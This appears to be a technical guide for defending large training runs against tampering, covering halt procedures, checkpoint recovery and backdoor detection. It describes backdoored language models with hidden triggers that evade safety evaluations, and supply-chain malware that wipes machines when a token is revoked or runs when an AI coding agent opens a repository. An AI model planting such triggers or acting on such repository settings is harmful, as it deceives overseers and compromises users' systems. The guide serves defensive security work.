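TrainCheck was tested on accidental bugs, and an attacker who knows its rules can try to follow them. It is therefore a useful addition to hashing but can't replace it.

### Comparing numbers exactly

When two runs should perform the same calculation, a team can compare their numbers directly. In one case at ByteDance, a faulty kernel corrupted a few numbers in a model's embedding table, and the loss changed by only 0.00001 in the first affected step. Engineers spent five days without finding the cause, but OpGuard, the company's tool for comparing runs bit by bit, located it in about 15 minutes.

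Many comparison tools allow small differences to avoid false alarms, so the size of a fault matters again. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 20 production bugs using OpGuard, which normally removes harmless sources of variation and then requires exact matches. When they left that variation in and allowed a tolerance of 0.00001, OpGuard found the exact location of only ten bugs. With a tolerance of 0.001, it found seven.

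Exact comparison needs a reference run with trusted code. It works less well for the updates a training team most wants to check, because a new library version may legitimately add numbers in a different order. The team can still use it for updates that shouldn't affect the arithmetic, such as a new logging package. OpGuard's usual debugging mode slows training by 25 to 45%, so it is better suited to a test of a few hundred steps. A lighter mode that checks for faulty machines slows training by about 1% and can stay on.

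### How much identical runs differ

If a team can't compare exact numbers, it can detect a tampered run only when that run differs from untampered runs by more than they normally vary. Several studies have measured that normal variation.

| What changed between runs | Model | Measured variation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing intended; same seed | Small and medium language models | Loss differed by at most 0.0029 |
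| Random seed | Small language models | Standard deviation of 0.0036 in loss |
| Random seed | 300 million parameters | Standard deviation of 0.008 in loss |
| Random seed | 3 billion parameters | Average benchmark score from 54.0 to 54.5 |
| Hardware and software effects only | Various neural networks | Up to 2.9% in accuracy, 52.4% for a single class |

The first row comes from *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), and the next three come from *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). The figures in the last row come from an earlier experiment cited in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026). That paper also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent may lead to a noticeably different model.

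If the loss varies between untampered runs with a standard deviation of 0.008, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 0.008 × √2, or about 0.011, and will stay below 0.022 about 95% of the time. Tampering that raises the loss by less than 0.022 usually won't stand out in a single pair of runs. Jiang and colleagues reproduced BLOOM's bug in a small model, where it raised the loss on held-out text by 0.014 after 2,000 steps and by 0.033 after 4,000. With a threshold of 0.022, the bug would have been hard to see at 2,000 steps but clear at 4,000.

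Averaging over more runs helps, but the cost rises quickly. To detect a difference d with 80% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, a team needs about this many clean runs and as many suspect ones:

```
n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)^2        s = standard deviation between runs

s = 0.008, d = 0.01:      10 runs of each kind
s = 0.008, d = 0.001:  1,000 runs of each kind
```

A frontier developer can't train its largest model even ten times to measure the noise in its scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating that noise from how much scores vary among the last few checkpoints of one run. For smaller tests, using the same seed and data order in the two runs being compared greatly reduces the noise, as the first row of the table suggests.

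Benchmark scores are often noisier than the loss. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which a test of about 1,000 questions had the usual sampling error of 3.4 percentage points, but retraining with a different seed caused roughly twice as much variation. The large swings for single classes also make targeted tampering harder to detect, since a small average change can hide a big change in one narrow ability.

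More runs don't help if the tests never trigger the altered behaviour. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase can leave the loss and every benchmark score unchanged. Accidental faults can also appear only under certain conditions. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) describes wrong results from matrix multiplication on Apple GPUs that persisted through 11 PyTorch releases. The errors occurred only with certain library versions, data sizes and memory layouts, so a test with small matrices could pass while a larger job gave wrong results.

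### Planting harmless changes

A team can measure its chance of catching a change by planting harmless ones and counting how many its checks find. Researchers already test tools this way. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) used 98 pairs of consecutive versions from six open-source projects. It compared each older version with a clean copy of the newer one and with three copies containing planted malware, for a total of 392 comparisons. *torchtest2* (2026) puts bugs into working PyTorch models to see which testing tools detect them.

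A team that plants edits to test complete hashing should mainly vary where it puts them. Sixty one-byte edits in the same folder will all give the same result, so the team learns little more from them than from one. To test human and automated review, the team should mainly vary the size of the update around the planted edit.

| Planted change | Where and when | Check that should find it |
|---|---|---|
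| An extra comment in one module | In the image, before the start | Start gate |
| An empty `.pth` file | In the package folder, before the start | List of file names |
| A harmless extra entry | In the kernel cache, before a restart | Start gate |
| A comment edited on one machine | During training, for five minutes | IMA log or hourly hashing |
| A call to a harmless internal address | In updates of 1, 10 and 300 files | Reviewers |
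| An update rule altered by 10%, 1% or 0.1% | In a short test run that the team then deletes | TrainCheck, loss monitoring |

The last test changes a model, so it should run on a separate test cluster. The changes should appear at night and on weekends as well as during working hours. Reviewers should also get untouched updates, without knowing which is which, so that the team can count false alarms. Newly written changes also help when the reviewer is a language model, because the model can't have seen them in its training data. For the same reason, *MalTotal* (2026) tested its detector on 260 malicious packages published after the model's training data ended.

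Somebody outside the team that runs the checks should keep a sealed list of the changes planted as tests, with their hashes and removal dates. Responders should treat every alarm as real until that person confirms an exact match with an entry on the list. Otherwise they could mistake an intruder's file for another test.

Suppose the checks catch every planted change in 60 tests. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. With one miss in 60, the limit rises to 7.7%. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 tests without a miss.

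These limits hold only for changes like those tested, and only if the tests are independent and the planted changes are a fair sample of that kind. If the team spreads 60 successful tests evenly over five places, each place gets only 12 tests and has a limit of 22%. The team should therefore run more tests where a miss would do the most damage. After a miss, it should fix the cause and start counting again, because the earlier results came from a system it has since changed.

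## Stopping the run

When a check finds a change, the team has minutes to decide what to stop, so it should make most of that decision beforehand. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that staff may choose containment measures faster if they have criteria and procedures ready. It also suggests automating some measures, such as halting an infected container, and letting staff choose others manually.

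### Which alarm stops what

A team can refuse to start a job, remove one machine, pause the whole job, or pause it and also cut off its network and credentials.

| Signal | Response | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Hash mismatch or unknown file at the start gate | Refuse to start | No dependency code has run yet |
| Hash mismatch on one machine, in a file that no program has loaded | Remove that machine | Check the same file on all other machines |
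| Hash mismatch in a loaded file, or on several machines | Pause, cut off network and credentials | The altered code may already have run |
| Unknown file in a start-up or package folder | Pause, cut off network and credentials | Every new Python process may run it |
| Unknown file in a scratch folder | Remove that machine | Treat as a loaded file if any program has used it |
| Failed attestation on one machine | Remove that machine and isolate it | Its own reports are no longer reliable |
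| Verifier unreachable during training | Admit no new machines; pause the whole job after an hour | Probably an outage, but possibly an attack |
| Confirmed public report that an approved package was malicious | Pause, cut off network and credentials | All machines have the package, and its hashes match |
| Odd training behaviour alone | Keep training and run a complete check at once | Pause if the check finds anything |

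IMA misses most Python modules by default, so the team often can't tell whether a program has loaded a changed file. When it can't tell, it should assume the program has. The problem may also extend beyond the machine the team removes. NIST warns that a superficial search of other possible targets can let an incident continue there unnoticed.

If the verifier becomes unreachable during training, the run continues for up to an hour, because every machine passed its last check and a network fault is more likely than an attack. The run stops after an hour without contact because an attacker could have cut the connection. A job that hasn't started yet waits until the verifier is reachable.

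A public report counts as confirmed once the registry quarantines the version or the maintainers acknowledge the attack. Until then, training can continue with all outside connections closed while someone examines the package.

### Why one machine stops them all

In synchronous training, each machine computes its share of a step, and all the machines combine their results before starting the next one. If one machine stops, the rest wait for it. The widely used scheduler Slurm lets the other processes keep running by default when one crashes, according to documentation from its developer, SchedMD. Thousands of GPUs can therefore sit idle until the communication software times out.

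Removing one machine pauses the whole job until a spare takes its place, and usually means restarting from a checkpoint. Meta's 100,000-GPU design avoids this by letting the other groups of machines keep training. That is a drawback after tampering, because those groups continue from weights that the tampered machine helped compute.

### How schedulers pause a job

Slurm can freeze a job with its suspend command, which sends each process a stop signal that it can ignore, waits two seconds by default, and then sends one that it can't. The frozen processes keep their memory and GPUs but release their processor cores, so Slurm may start another job on the same machine and disturb the evidence. Sending the stop signal with a different command, `scancel`, keeps the cores reserved, and SchedMD's manual page *scontrol* describes this as preferable in many cases.

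Kubernetes also has a suspend setting for jobs. According to Kubernetes' *Jobs*, it signals a job's pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs containers) to shut down and gives them time to save their progress. Kubernetes' *KEP-2232*, the design proposal for this feature, adds that Kubernetes then removes the pods completely, so whatever was in their memory is lost. An administrator who wants to freeze the pods has to pause the containers on each host instead. The suspend setting is more useful for the start gate, since a job created with it switched on has no pods until another program releases the job.

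| Command | Time suspect code can keep running | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm, `scontrol suspend` | 2 seconds by default | Memory and GPUs, but not processor cores |
| Slurm, `scancel --signal=STOP --full` | None | Memory, GPUs and processor cores |
| Slurm, `scancel` | 30 seconds by default | Files on disk |
| Slurm, `scancel --signal=KILL` | None | Files on disk; the machines stay reserved |
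| Kubernetes, suspend | The grace period, 30 seconds in the documentation's example | Files stored outside the pods |

Both schedulers also restart failed jobs, which can interfere with a halt. By default, Slurm can requeue a batch job after a machine fails. Kubernetes replaces a failed pod after a delay that starts at 10 seconds and doubles with each failure, and by default it marks the job as failed after six retries. A rule can make Kubernetes end all of a job's pods when one exits with a particular error code, but tampered code could exit with a different one, so the order to stop should come from the checker, outside the job.

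Slurm can also run a health check on every machine at regular intervals. The check can drain a machine, which means Slurm sends it no new jobs but doesn't stop a job that is already running. Slurm kills any health check that takes longer than 60 seconds, so a slow hash might never finish. The team should count an unfinished check as a failed one.

### Why a graceful stop may be wrong

Schedulers normally give a program time to finish because an abrupt stop wastes work. According to ManKier's *scancel*, cancelling a Slurm job first resumes any suspended processes, then signals them to terminate, and kills them only after a waiting period. If a team suspends a job and later cancels it in the usual way, the suspect code resumes and can run for another 30 seconds.

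Training programs often use the grace period before a forced stop to write a final checkpoint. Tampered code could alter that checkpoint, delete its own traces or, if the network is still open, send out more data. If the job keeps only its newest few checkpoints, saving another may also delete the last clean one. The grace period can also last longer than configured because, according to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*, it starts over in full if the program managing a machine's pods restarts during it.

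A graceful stop is still better when nothing suggests that code has changed, such as when the verifier has been unreachable for an hour. The final checkpoint preserves the run's progress, and the team can wait to approve the checkpoint until a complete check passes.

Even a kill signal doesn't always work at once. SchedMD's *Job not ending with signals*, a support case from 2022, explains that a process can get stuck waiting, usually because of a network file system problem. Slurm stopped trying to end one such job after a minute. Cutting off a training job's storage could also leave its processes stuck. A stuck process isn't running its own code, but it may continue if the storage comes back. It is safer to keep the storage connected and have the storage system refuse the job's writes until the processes have stopped.

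### The halt in order

For the most serious alarms in the table, the team should halt the job in this order:

1. Block new workers. An administrator puts a hold on the job so that Slurm can't restart it, drains its machines, and keeps spares from joining. The hold alone doesn't stop a running job.
2. Cut network access at the switches or another point that the suspect machines can't control. This includes traffic between the training machines. Only the restricted storage connection and a narrow path for the responders stay open.
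3. Revoke the job's credentials from a machine outside the cluster, and make its storage read-only.
4. Freeze all processes, then close the storage connection.
5. Copy memory and disks for the investigation, without switching the machines off.
6. Mark every checkpoint written since the last verified point as untrusted. This point is the latest moment at which a complete check of every machine passed. The mark belongs in the storage system's records, where the job can't change it, and the files themselves stay.

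The team should script the first four steps and rehearse them, because typing commands for 1,250 machines by hand would take far too long.

Freezing the Slurm job isn't enough for step 4. Slurm tracks the processes it started and their descendants, but malware may have installed a separate background service, as it did in the March attack on LiteLLM. That service keeps running after the job stops, so responders need a list of every process on the host.

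The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because revoking a credential can set off a trap. In August 2026, an attacker took over the account behind keyv and cacheable, two families of widely used JavaScript packages. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes a background program in the malware that tried a stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. Once GitHub rejected the token, the program would run whatever commands the attacker had supplied. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* reports that in the Mini Shai-Hulud attacks of May 2026, revoking the token would have deleted a developer's home directory. Yet the usual advice is to revoke quickly. The security company Socket, quoted in heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, told victims of another Mini Shai-Hulud attack to replace all secrets immediately.

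An isolated machine gets no answer from GitHub, so revoking the token doesn't set off the trap there. Marinho still recommends saving the evidence and removing the malware before replacing any credentials. On a training cluster, waiting that long could be risky because thieves may already be using copied keys on other machines. The team can immediately revoke short-lived keys that exist only on the isolated machines. If a key is also on developers' laptops, the team should isolate those laptops before revoking it. A different trap might react to losing the network, so the freeze should follow the network cut within seconds.

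The evidence can also disappear. The keyv malware deleted its background program after 24 hours. But copying every machine's memory isn't practical for a large job. If 1,250 machines each have 2 TB of memory, copying it all to shared storage at 20 GB a second would take about 35 hours. Copying one machine's memory at 1 GB a second takes 33 minutes. Responders can copy the memory of the machine that raised the alarm and of a few others for comparison, and save only logs and changed files from the rest.

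They should also be careful how they open what they copied. The keyv source repository contained settings that ran the malware when someone opened its folder in a code editor or with an AI coding agent. Marinho points out that this could happen to a security engineer who downloaded the repository to investigate.

### When stopping pays

Stopping makes sense when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss that stopping would still prevent, and C the cost of stopping. Suppose a job uses 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, the halt lasts 45 minutes, and restarting from the last checkpoint loses 15 minutes of work:

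```
stop when   p × L > C

C = 10,000 × $2.50 × (45 + 15) / 60 = $25,000
L = $5,000,000
p > 25,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.5%
```

Stopping the run is worthwhile if at least one in 200 such alarms is real. All of these figures are assumptions, and L is the least certain. The next table uses different values, which are also assumptions.

| Change to the example | C | L | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
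| None | $25,000 | $5 million | 0.5% |
| 768 GPUs and a less valuable model | $1,920 | $500,000 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 GPUs | $250,000 | $5 million | 5% |
| Halt lasts 12 hours | $306,250 | $5 million | 6% |
| Tampering would waste four hours of training and do no other harm | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% |
| Two-minute freeze with no lost work | $833 | $5 million | 0.02% |

How strong an alarm must be to justify stopping the run depends on how long the halt will last. A team that can remove a few machines to investigate and resume the job on spares can reasonably stop for much weaker alarms than a team that needs to halt for half a day.

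L includes only losses that stopping can still prevent. A halt usually comes too late to prevent password theft, although it may keep the thief from using the passwords inside the cluster. Model weights take longer to steal. Copying a 550-billion-parameter model (1.1 TB) at 10 gigabits a second takes about 15 minutes, so cutting the network one minute into the copy keeps more than nine-tenths of the data inside.

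Estimating p is harder, because most teams have seen few real attacks or none. Suppose the last 40 alarms of one kind were all false. By the same calculation as for planted changes, the true share of attacks could still be as high as 7%. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.5% would take about 600 false alarms in a row. A short run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence for ignoring the next one, although the 7% is an upper limit and not an estimate of the share.

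When training behaves oddly, continuing usually has a lower expected cost than halting. If one in 10,000 unexplained jumps in the training loss came from tampering, the expected cost of continuing would be $500, compared with $25,000 for a halt. A complete hash check costs almost nothing in comparison and would considerably raise or lower the estimated probability of tampering.

### The case against automatic halts

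A large run can afford some false alarms. One false halt a week during a ten-week run would cost $250,000 in the example, or 0.6% of the $42 million spent on GPUs. The greater harm is that people who have seen dozens of harmless mismatches will start to approve restarts without looking. Ordinary maintenance can produce such alarms, as Keylime's trouble with unexpected system updates shows. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to release fixes faster, and a training team that is behind schedule will feel similar pressure.

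An attacker can also cause halts on purpose. Anyone who can write a harmless file to one machine can trigger an alarm, and repeating this every hour would stop training from making much progress. Overloading the verifier or filing false malware reports might have the same effect. The attacker may want to delay the run or hope that someone switches off the check that keeps interrupting it.

Halting the run shows an intruder that the team has noticed something. NIST mentions that some organisations redirect intruders to an isolated copy of the system to watch what they do, but warns that delaying containment can be dangerous because the intruder may reach other systems. Because every machine holds model weights, watching the intruder is hardly worth that risk.

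These objections argue against making every alarm trigger the most drastic response. A team can begin with measures that cost little and go further only if the alarm holds up:

```
at once        close outside connections, block new workers
to 2 minutes   freeze the job, repeat the check from another system
at 2 minutes   false alarm: resume
               confirmed or check unfinished: carry out the full halt
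               still unclear: ask the people on call
at 12 minutes  no decision: carry out the full halt
```

This sequence is for a mismatch that might be an error. If an approved package is confirmed to be malicious, there is nothing to recheck and the full halt should begin immediately. A short freeze may delay the job by only the two minutes it lasts, but during a longer one the connections between machines may time out, and the job then has to restart from a checkpoint.

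OpenAI took limited measures of this kind in May 2026, when the TanStack attack affected two employee devices. The company isolated the affected systems and temporarily restricted code deployment, according to NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library*. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence of compromised production systems or altered software, but the company still replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications.

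The repeated check helps only if it can fail for different reasons than the original one. For example, the storage system can hash the file directly, without going through the suspect machine's kernel. If the original check raises one false alarm a week and the second wrongly confirms one in 50 of them, the team gets about one false halt a year. But requiring both checks to agree lets more attacks through. If each independently catches 99% of changes, both catch only about 98%, so a disagreement should go to a person rather than cancel the alarm.

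That person needs a deadline, and the run must stop if they don't respond by then. Waiting ten minutes costs about $4,200 in the example. Without a deadline, an alarm in the middle of the night could go unanswered for hours, and attacks do happen at that time. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the tampered version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 4:39 a.m. in California.

Removing the affected machine after every confirmed file change makes deliberate false alarms harder to repeat, because an attacker who wants to stop the job again needs access to another machine. Real file changes on several machines suggest that someone has wide access to the cluster, which justifies a full halt anyway.

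More precise rules also reduce interruptions. A team that knows which programs use a file can often remove one machine instead of halting the job.

### Overriding a halt

Some halts will be wrong, and staff who have no legitimate way to end them will bypass the check. An override should require approval from two people, at least one from outside the training team, since that team loses the most from a delay. Each override should apply to one file hash on named machines and expire after a set time. If the file turns out to be a legitimate update, the team should approve a new baseline instead of renewing the override.

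The override log should be kept on a system that the training team can't edit. It should record who approved each override, what evidence they had and what the investigation later found. Someone outside the team can then see whether one check causes most of the false alarms and have it fixed. The log also shows when people have begun to approve overrides within seconds.

If an administrator puts a Slurm job on hold, its owner can't release it, but any single administrator can. An account coordinator, who may belong to the training team, can also resume a suspended job. To require two approvals, the organisation can move these rights from individual staff to a small separate service, which releases a job only after both approvers have signed. A sealed emergency account may still be necessary in case that service fails, and any use of the account should alert people outside the training team.

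## Deciding what can be kept and when to resume

After a halt, the team goes back to the last verified point and treats everything produced since then as suspect. If a complete check passed at 00:00 and the next one failed at 06:00, the change could have happened at any time in between, so only checkpoints from 00:00 or earlier are outside the suspect period. On 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour, those six hours of training cost $150,000. With hourly checks, the team would lose one hour, or $25,000.

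A change goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, but the team usually has to discard the whole interval's training because it doesn't know when the change happened. If the job saves checkpoints at half past each hour, the newest usable one is from 23:30, and the team loses another half hour.

Attestation records can sometimes shorten the suspect period. If the verifier first received the altered file's hash at 04:10, and IMA records that file however it is loaded, the 04:00 checkpoint is probably usable. The file's modification time is poor evidence because an administrator can set it to anything.

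### When the earlier pass doesn't help

The pass at 00:00 covers only the code the check read. If the altered file was in a kernel cache that the check skipped, the suspect period starts at the last time other evidence shows the cache was clean, such as when the job mounted it empty.

A package that was already malicious when the team approved it passes every check, so the suspect period starts at the approval. If that was three weeks ago, the training since then cost $12.6 million, so it is worth finding out what the code did before discarding anything.

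### What the investigation has to establish

Investigators need to answer four questions, roughly in this order:

1. What changed? They compare the altered file with the approved copy on a separate machine, without starting Python from the suspect image.
2. Did any process load it? The IMA log answers this for programs and compiled libraries. For a Python module, they should assume that the first restart or new worker after the change loaded it.
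3. What could it reach? This depends on the process's rights, its storage, the credentials in its environment and the machines it could contact. Records from network switches are more reliable than logs on the suspect machine.
4. Did it touch the training itself?

The fourth question is the hardest, because altered code can affect several parts of the training state.

| Part | Possible tampering | How to check |
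|---|---|---|
| Data | Add, drop or reorder examples | Hash the data files and work out again which examples each step should have used |
| Gradients | Scale or replace some corrections to the weights | Re-run the step |
| Random seeds | Choose which examples or connections the model skips | Compare the saved random state with the expected one |
| Saved weights and optimiser state | Edit them before or after saving | Compare the file with the storage system's hash, then re-run the segment that produced it |

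The first check is easier if the team planned for it. In the training run by Donaghy and colleagues, the order of the data depends only on the seed and the list of data files, not on the number of machines, so an investigator can use a single computer to reconstruct what any step should have read.

The loss curve is rarely enough to decide what can be kept from a training run. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered 10% of the values in a training run by up to 10%. The loss initially differed by less than 5% from that of an unaltered run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

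### Stolen credentials and a possibly altered model

The two kinds of damage have different suspect periods and different remedies, so the team should assign them to different people.

| | Stolen credentials | Possibly altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect period starts | When the code first ran anywhere, including reviewers' laptops and build machines | At the last verified point, or at approval |
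| Suspect period ends | When the old keys stop working | When the training processes stop |
| Remedy | Replace every key the code could read | Return to an earlier checkpoint, or re-run the suspect segments |
| Evidence that it worked | The old keys fail when someone tries them | The re-run gives the same hashes |

A stolen key that allows writing to storage can also lead to an altered model, so the people handling credentials should report any such key. The others can then compare the datasets and checkpoints with their recorded hashes.

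### Re-running a segment

To test a suspect segment, the team loads its starting checkpoint on rebuilt machines, trains the same steps with the approved code, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the checkpoint the original run saved. If the hashes match, the original run reached the same result as the approved code would have. Along with the weights, Zhou and colleagues restore the optimiser state, the random-number state, the position in the data and the scheduler's counters, and they fix the order in which machines combine their results.

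Re-running a six-hour suspect period saves nothing, because it takes as much compute as training those hours again, so the team can simply keep the new result. If the suspect period is three weeks long, hourly checkpoints divide it into 504 segments, each with its own starting point. The team can then re-run many segments at the same time, or only some of them.

A single matching segment proves little about the ones before it. Suppose the tampered code altered the weights only in hour 100. The re-run of hour 100 won't match, but the re-run of hour 101 will match exactly, because it starts from the altered checkpoint. The newest checkpoint can be cleared only if every segment between it and a trusted checkpoint matches.

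If the code kept interfering once it had begun, a binary search finds the beginning quickly:

```
504 segments; tampering in every segment from 312 onwards

re-run 252   matches    began after 252
re-run 378   differs    began at 378 or earlier
re-run 315   differs    began at 315 or earlier
...
after 9 re-runs         began at 312
```

In this example, nine re-runs would cost $225,000 and save 311 hours of training worth $7.8 million. But the search can go wrong if the code interfered only now and then. Re-running a random sample of 50 of the 504 segments would find a single altered hour only 10% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, so one altered hour could matter.

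*SciCheck* (2026) describes a system in which the trainer records hashes of the checkpoints before segments are chosen at random for checking. To save space, the trainer then deletes the segments that weren't chosen. This suits routine audits, but an investigator who becomes suspicious weeks later may need the deleted segments.

Storage limits how many checkpoints can be kept. At 14 bytes per parameter for weights and optimiser state, one checkpoint of a 550-billion-parameter model takes up 7.7 terabytes, and 504 of them take up 3.9 petabytes. Saving checkpoints less often reduces the storage needed, but each re-run then covers more steps. *OVIG* (2026) leaves this trade-off as a setting for each deployment.

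### Finding the step that differs

Once a re-run differs from the original, investigators can find the exact operation where the two part ways. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, designed a procedure for two companies that claim different results for the same training job. It compares about 20 checkpoint hashes from each run, picks the first interval that ends differently, re-runs only that interval with finer checkpoints, and repeats:

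```
share of training re-run = 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + ... = 1/19, or about 5%
```

The procedure compares the inputs and outputs of each mathematical operation within the step it finds. An investigator can tell which library function to examine from the first operation with equal inputs but different outputs. When Zheng and colleagues hashed the output of every GPU kernel, training took almost eight times as long, whereas hashing only what GPUs sent each other added 4.3% to training time. They therefore hash what GPUs send each other first, and hash every kernel's output only for the group of GPUs that differs.

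A defective GPU can also cause a mismatch. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, some gave a wrong result in every re-run and others in as few as one in 100 million. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of them. The team should therefore repeat a mismatching segment on a second set of machines. If the two re-runs agree but differ from the original, the original checkpoint is wrong and the team should discard it, whether an attacker or a faulty GPU corrupted it.

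### Why the same training differs between GPUs

All of this assumes that untampered re-runs match exactly, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Different types of GPU have different numbers of computing units and different memory, so they add up long lists of numbers in different orders. A framework's deterministic setting usually fixes the order only for one type of machine. Even on the same type, changing the layout can change the result. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a job from 64 to 128 GPUs shifted the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

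A method from 2024 dealt with the difference between GPU types by controlling the rounding. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained in 64-bit precision and rounded to 32 bits after each intermediate calculation, which removes most of the small differences. It fails when two GPUs land on either side of a rounding boundary, so the original run keeps a log of which way it rounded those values. With whole numbers in place of 32-bit ones, it works like this:

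| Case | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | Ordinary rounding | With the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a boundary | 1.4999 | 1.5001 | 1 and 2 | Log says "down", so both get 1 |
| Near a whole number | 2.0001 | 1.9999 | 2 and 2 | No entry, so both get 2 |

The second case shows why the log must leave some values out. If the log recorded "down" there too, GPU 2 would round 1.9999 to 1. With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly replicated the training of ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. But the original run has to write the log, so a team can use the method after an incident only if it set up logging before that run.

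### Exact re-runs at larger scale

Later systems handle larger models, mostly by fixing the order of every sum. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that, in training with 4-bit numbers, sums often fit into a 32-bit result without rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference. The system runs a quick check for rounding and recalculates the sum exactly wherever the check is inconclusive.

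| Work | Training shown | Results match across | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | Language model with 1 billion parameters | GPU types | About 60% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Complete run, 1.6 billion parameters | NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors, Apple chips | About 5 times slower |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 200 steps, 8 billion parameters | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, different layouts | 12 to 61% in the larger tests |
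| Zheng and colleagues | ByteDance's production jobs | Repeated runs with the same settings | Under 0.01% |

The last row is the most useful for a team investigating its own run, since the team usually still has the same type of GPU and can use the same layout. The slowdown from deterministic mode depends on the kernels, though. According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of one widely used attention kernel can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. A team should measure the slowdown on its own job and, if it is small, leave deterministic mode on for the whole run.

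When the suspect code is a GPU driver or a closed NVIDIA library, it is worth the extra work to re-run the computation on AMD GPUs and check that the results match. The AMD run doesn't use the suspect code, so the tampering can't produce the same wrong result in both runs.

### Why a suspect model can't test its way back

If exact re-runs aren't possible, a team can run its usual evaluations on the checkpoint before deciding whether to keep it, but normal scores don't rule out a backdoor. In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learned to answer questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agreed with the user. On prompts without the phrase, a well-hidden backdoor of this kind leaves accuracy at its usual 88%.

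Guessing the trigger is impractical because three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make a trillion possible phrases, and a million test prompts would cover only one in a million of them. The trigger may also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that behave well in standard safety evaluations but behave differently when, for instance, a certain year appears in their instructions.

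Tools that look inside the model do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner that reconstructs triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner reconstructed triggers less consistently for a backdoor whose output varied. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) came close to finding one trigger, a special marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". It produced related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator who tried the phrases might therefore dismiss a strong hint.

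Another approach compares the weights before and after the suspect training. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of the 47 updates that contained a backdoor redirecting web addresses, and 7 of 320 clean updates. When its instructions described the redirect as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. Whoever writes those instructions should therefore be independent of the team that made the change.

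These rates show how much a clean result is worth. Suppose the investigation leaves a 10% chance that the code planted a backdoor, and this reviewer finds nothing:

```
backdoor, missed:        0.10 × 7/47     = 0.015
no backdoor, no flag:    0.90 × 313/320  = 0.880

chance of a backdoor now: 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.880) = 1.7%
```

That improvement is real, but it holds only for backdoors like those in the test, and an attacker can choose another kind. The updates in the study also came from fine-tuning, and hours of large-scale pretraining may change the weights in ways that make a backdoor harder to detect. A clean scan is therefore only a weak reason to keep a checkpoint, although a flag is still a good reason to discard one.

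*Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors, though specialised methods have reduced them in some tested models. The team should therefore discard suspect checkpoints by default. It can keep one if an unbroken chain of re-runs matches, or if the investigation shows that no process loaded the altered code and no stolen key gave write access to the checkpoints.

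### Conditions for resuming

Training can start again when all five of these conditions hold:

1. The team has rebuilt every affected machine from approved images, including firmware, instead of deleting the files it knows to be bad. Malware may have installed something that nobody has found.
2. New credentials are ready and the old ones no longer work. The team should create the new ones after rebuilding the machines, or the malware could steal them too. Somebody should try each old key, since LiteLLM's October attacker got in with one that the company had meant to revoke.
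3. A corrected baseline is in force under a higher number. It leaves out the malicious hash and covers any place that the earlier checks missed.
4. The team can explain how the change got in and has closed that route.
5. A named person, from outside the training team, has signed the decision.

People will argue most about the fourth condition, because an investigation can take weeks while thousands of GPUs sit idle. After a hardware fault, ByteDance removes the affected group of machines, resumes within an hour and looks for the defective GPU afterwards. That works because a broken chip stays broken and its fault can't spread to another machine. But an intruder can get in the same way again, and rebuilding the machines gives no protection if the stolen account used to alter them still works.

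Sometimes the evidence is gone and nobody will ever find the cause. The team can then close every plausible route, go back to a checkpoint from before the earliest one could have been open, and check more often for the first few weeks. The signer has to accept that risk explicitly, in a record such as this one, with invented details:

```
resume      baseline 17
from        step 41,200, checkpoint sha256:5e1b...90aa
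discarded   steps 41,201 to 42,280
cause       altered library on 3 hosts, through a stolen administrator key
closed      key revoked and tested; hosts rebuilt
unknown     how the key was stolen
extra       full check every 10 minutes for 3 weeks
signed      M. Poe
```

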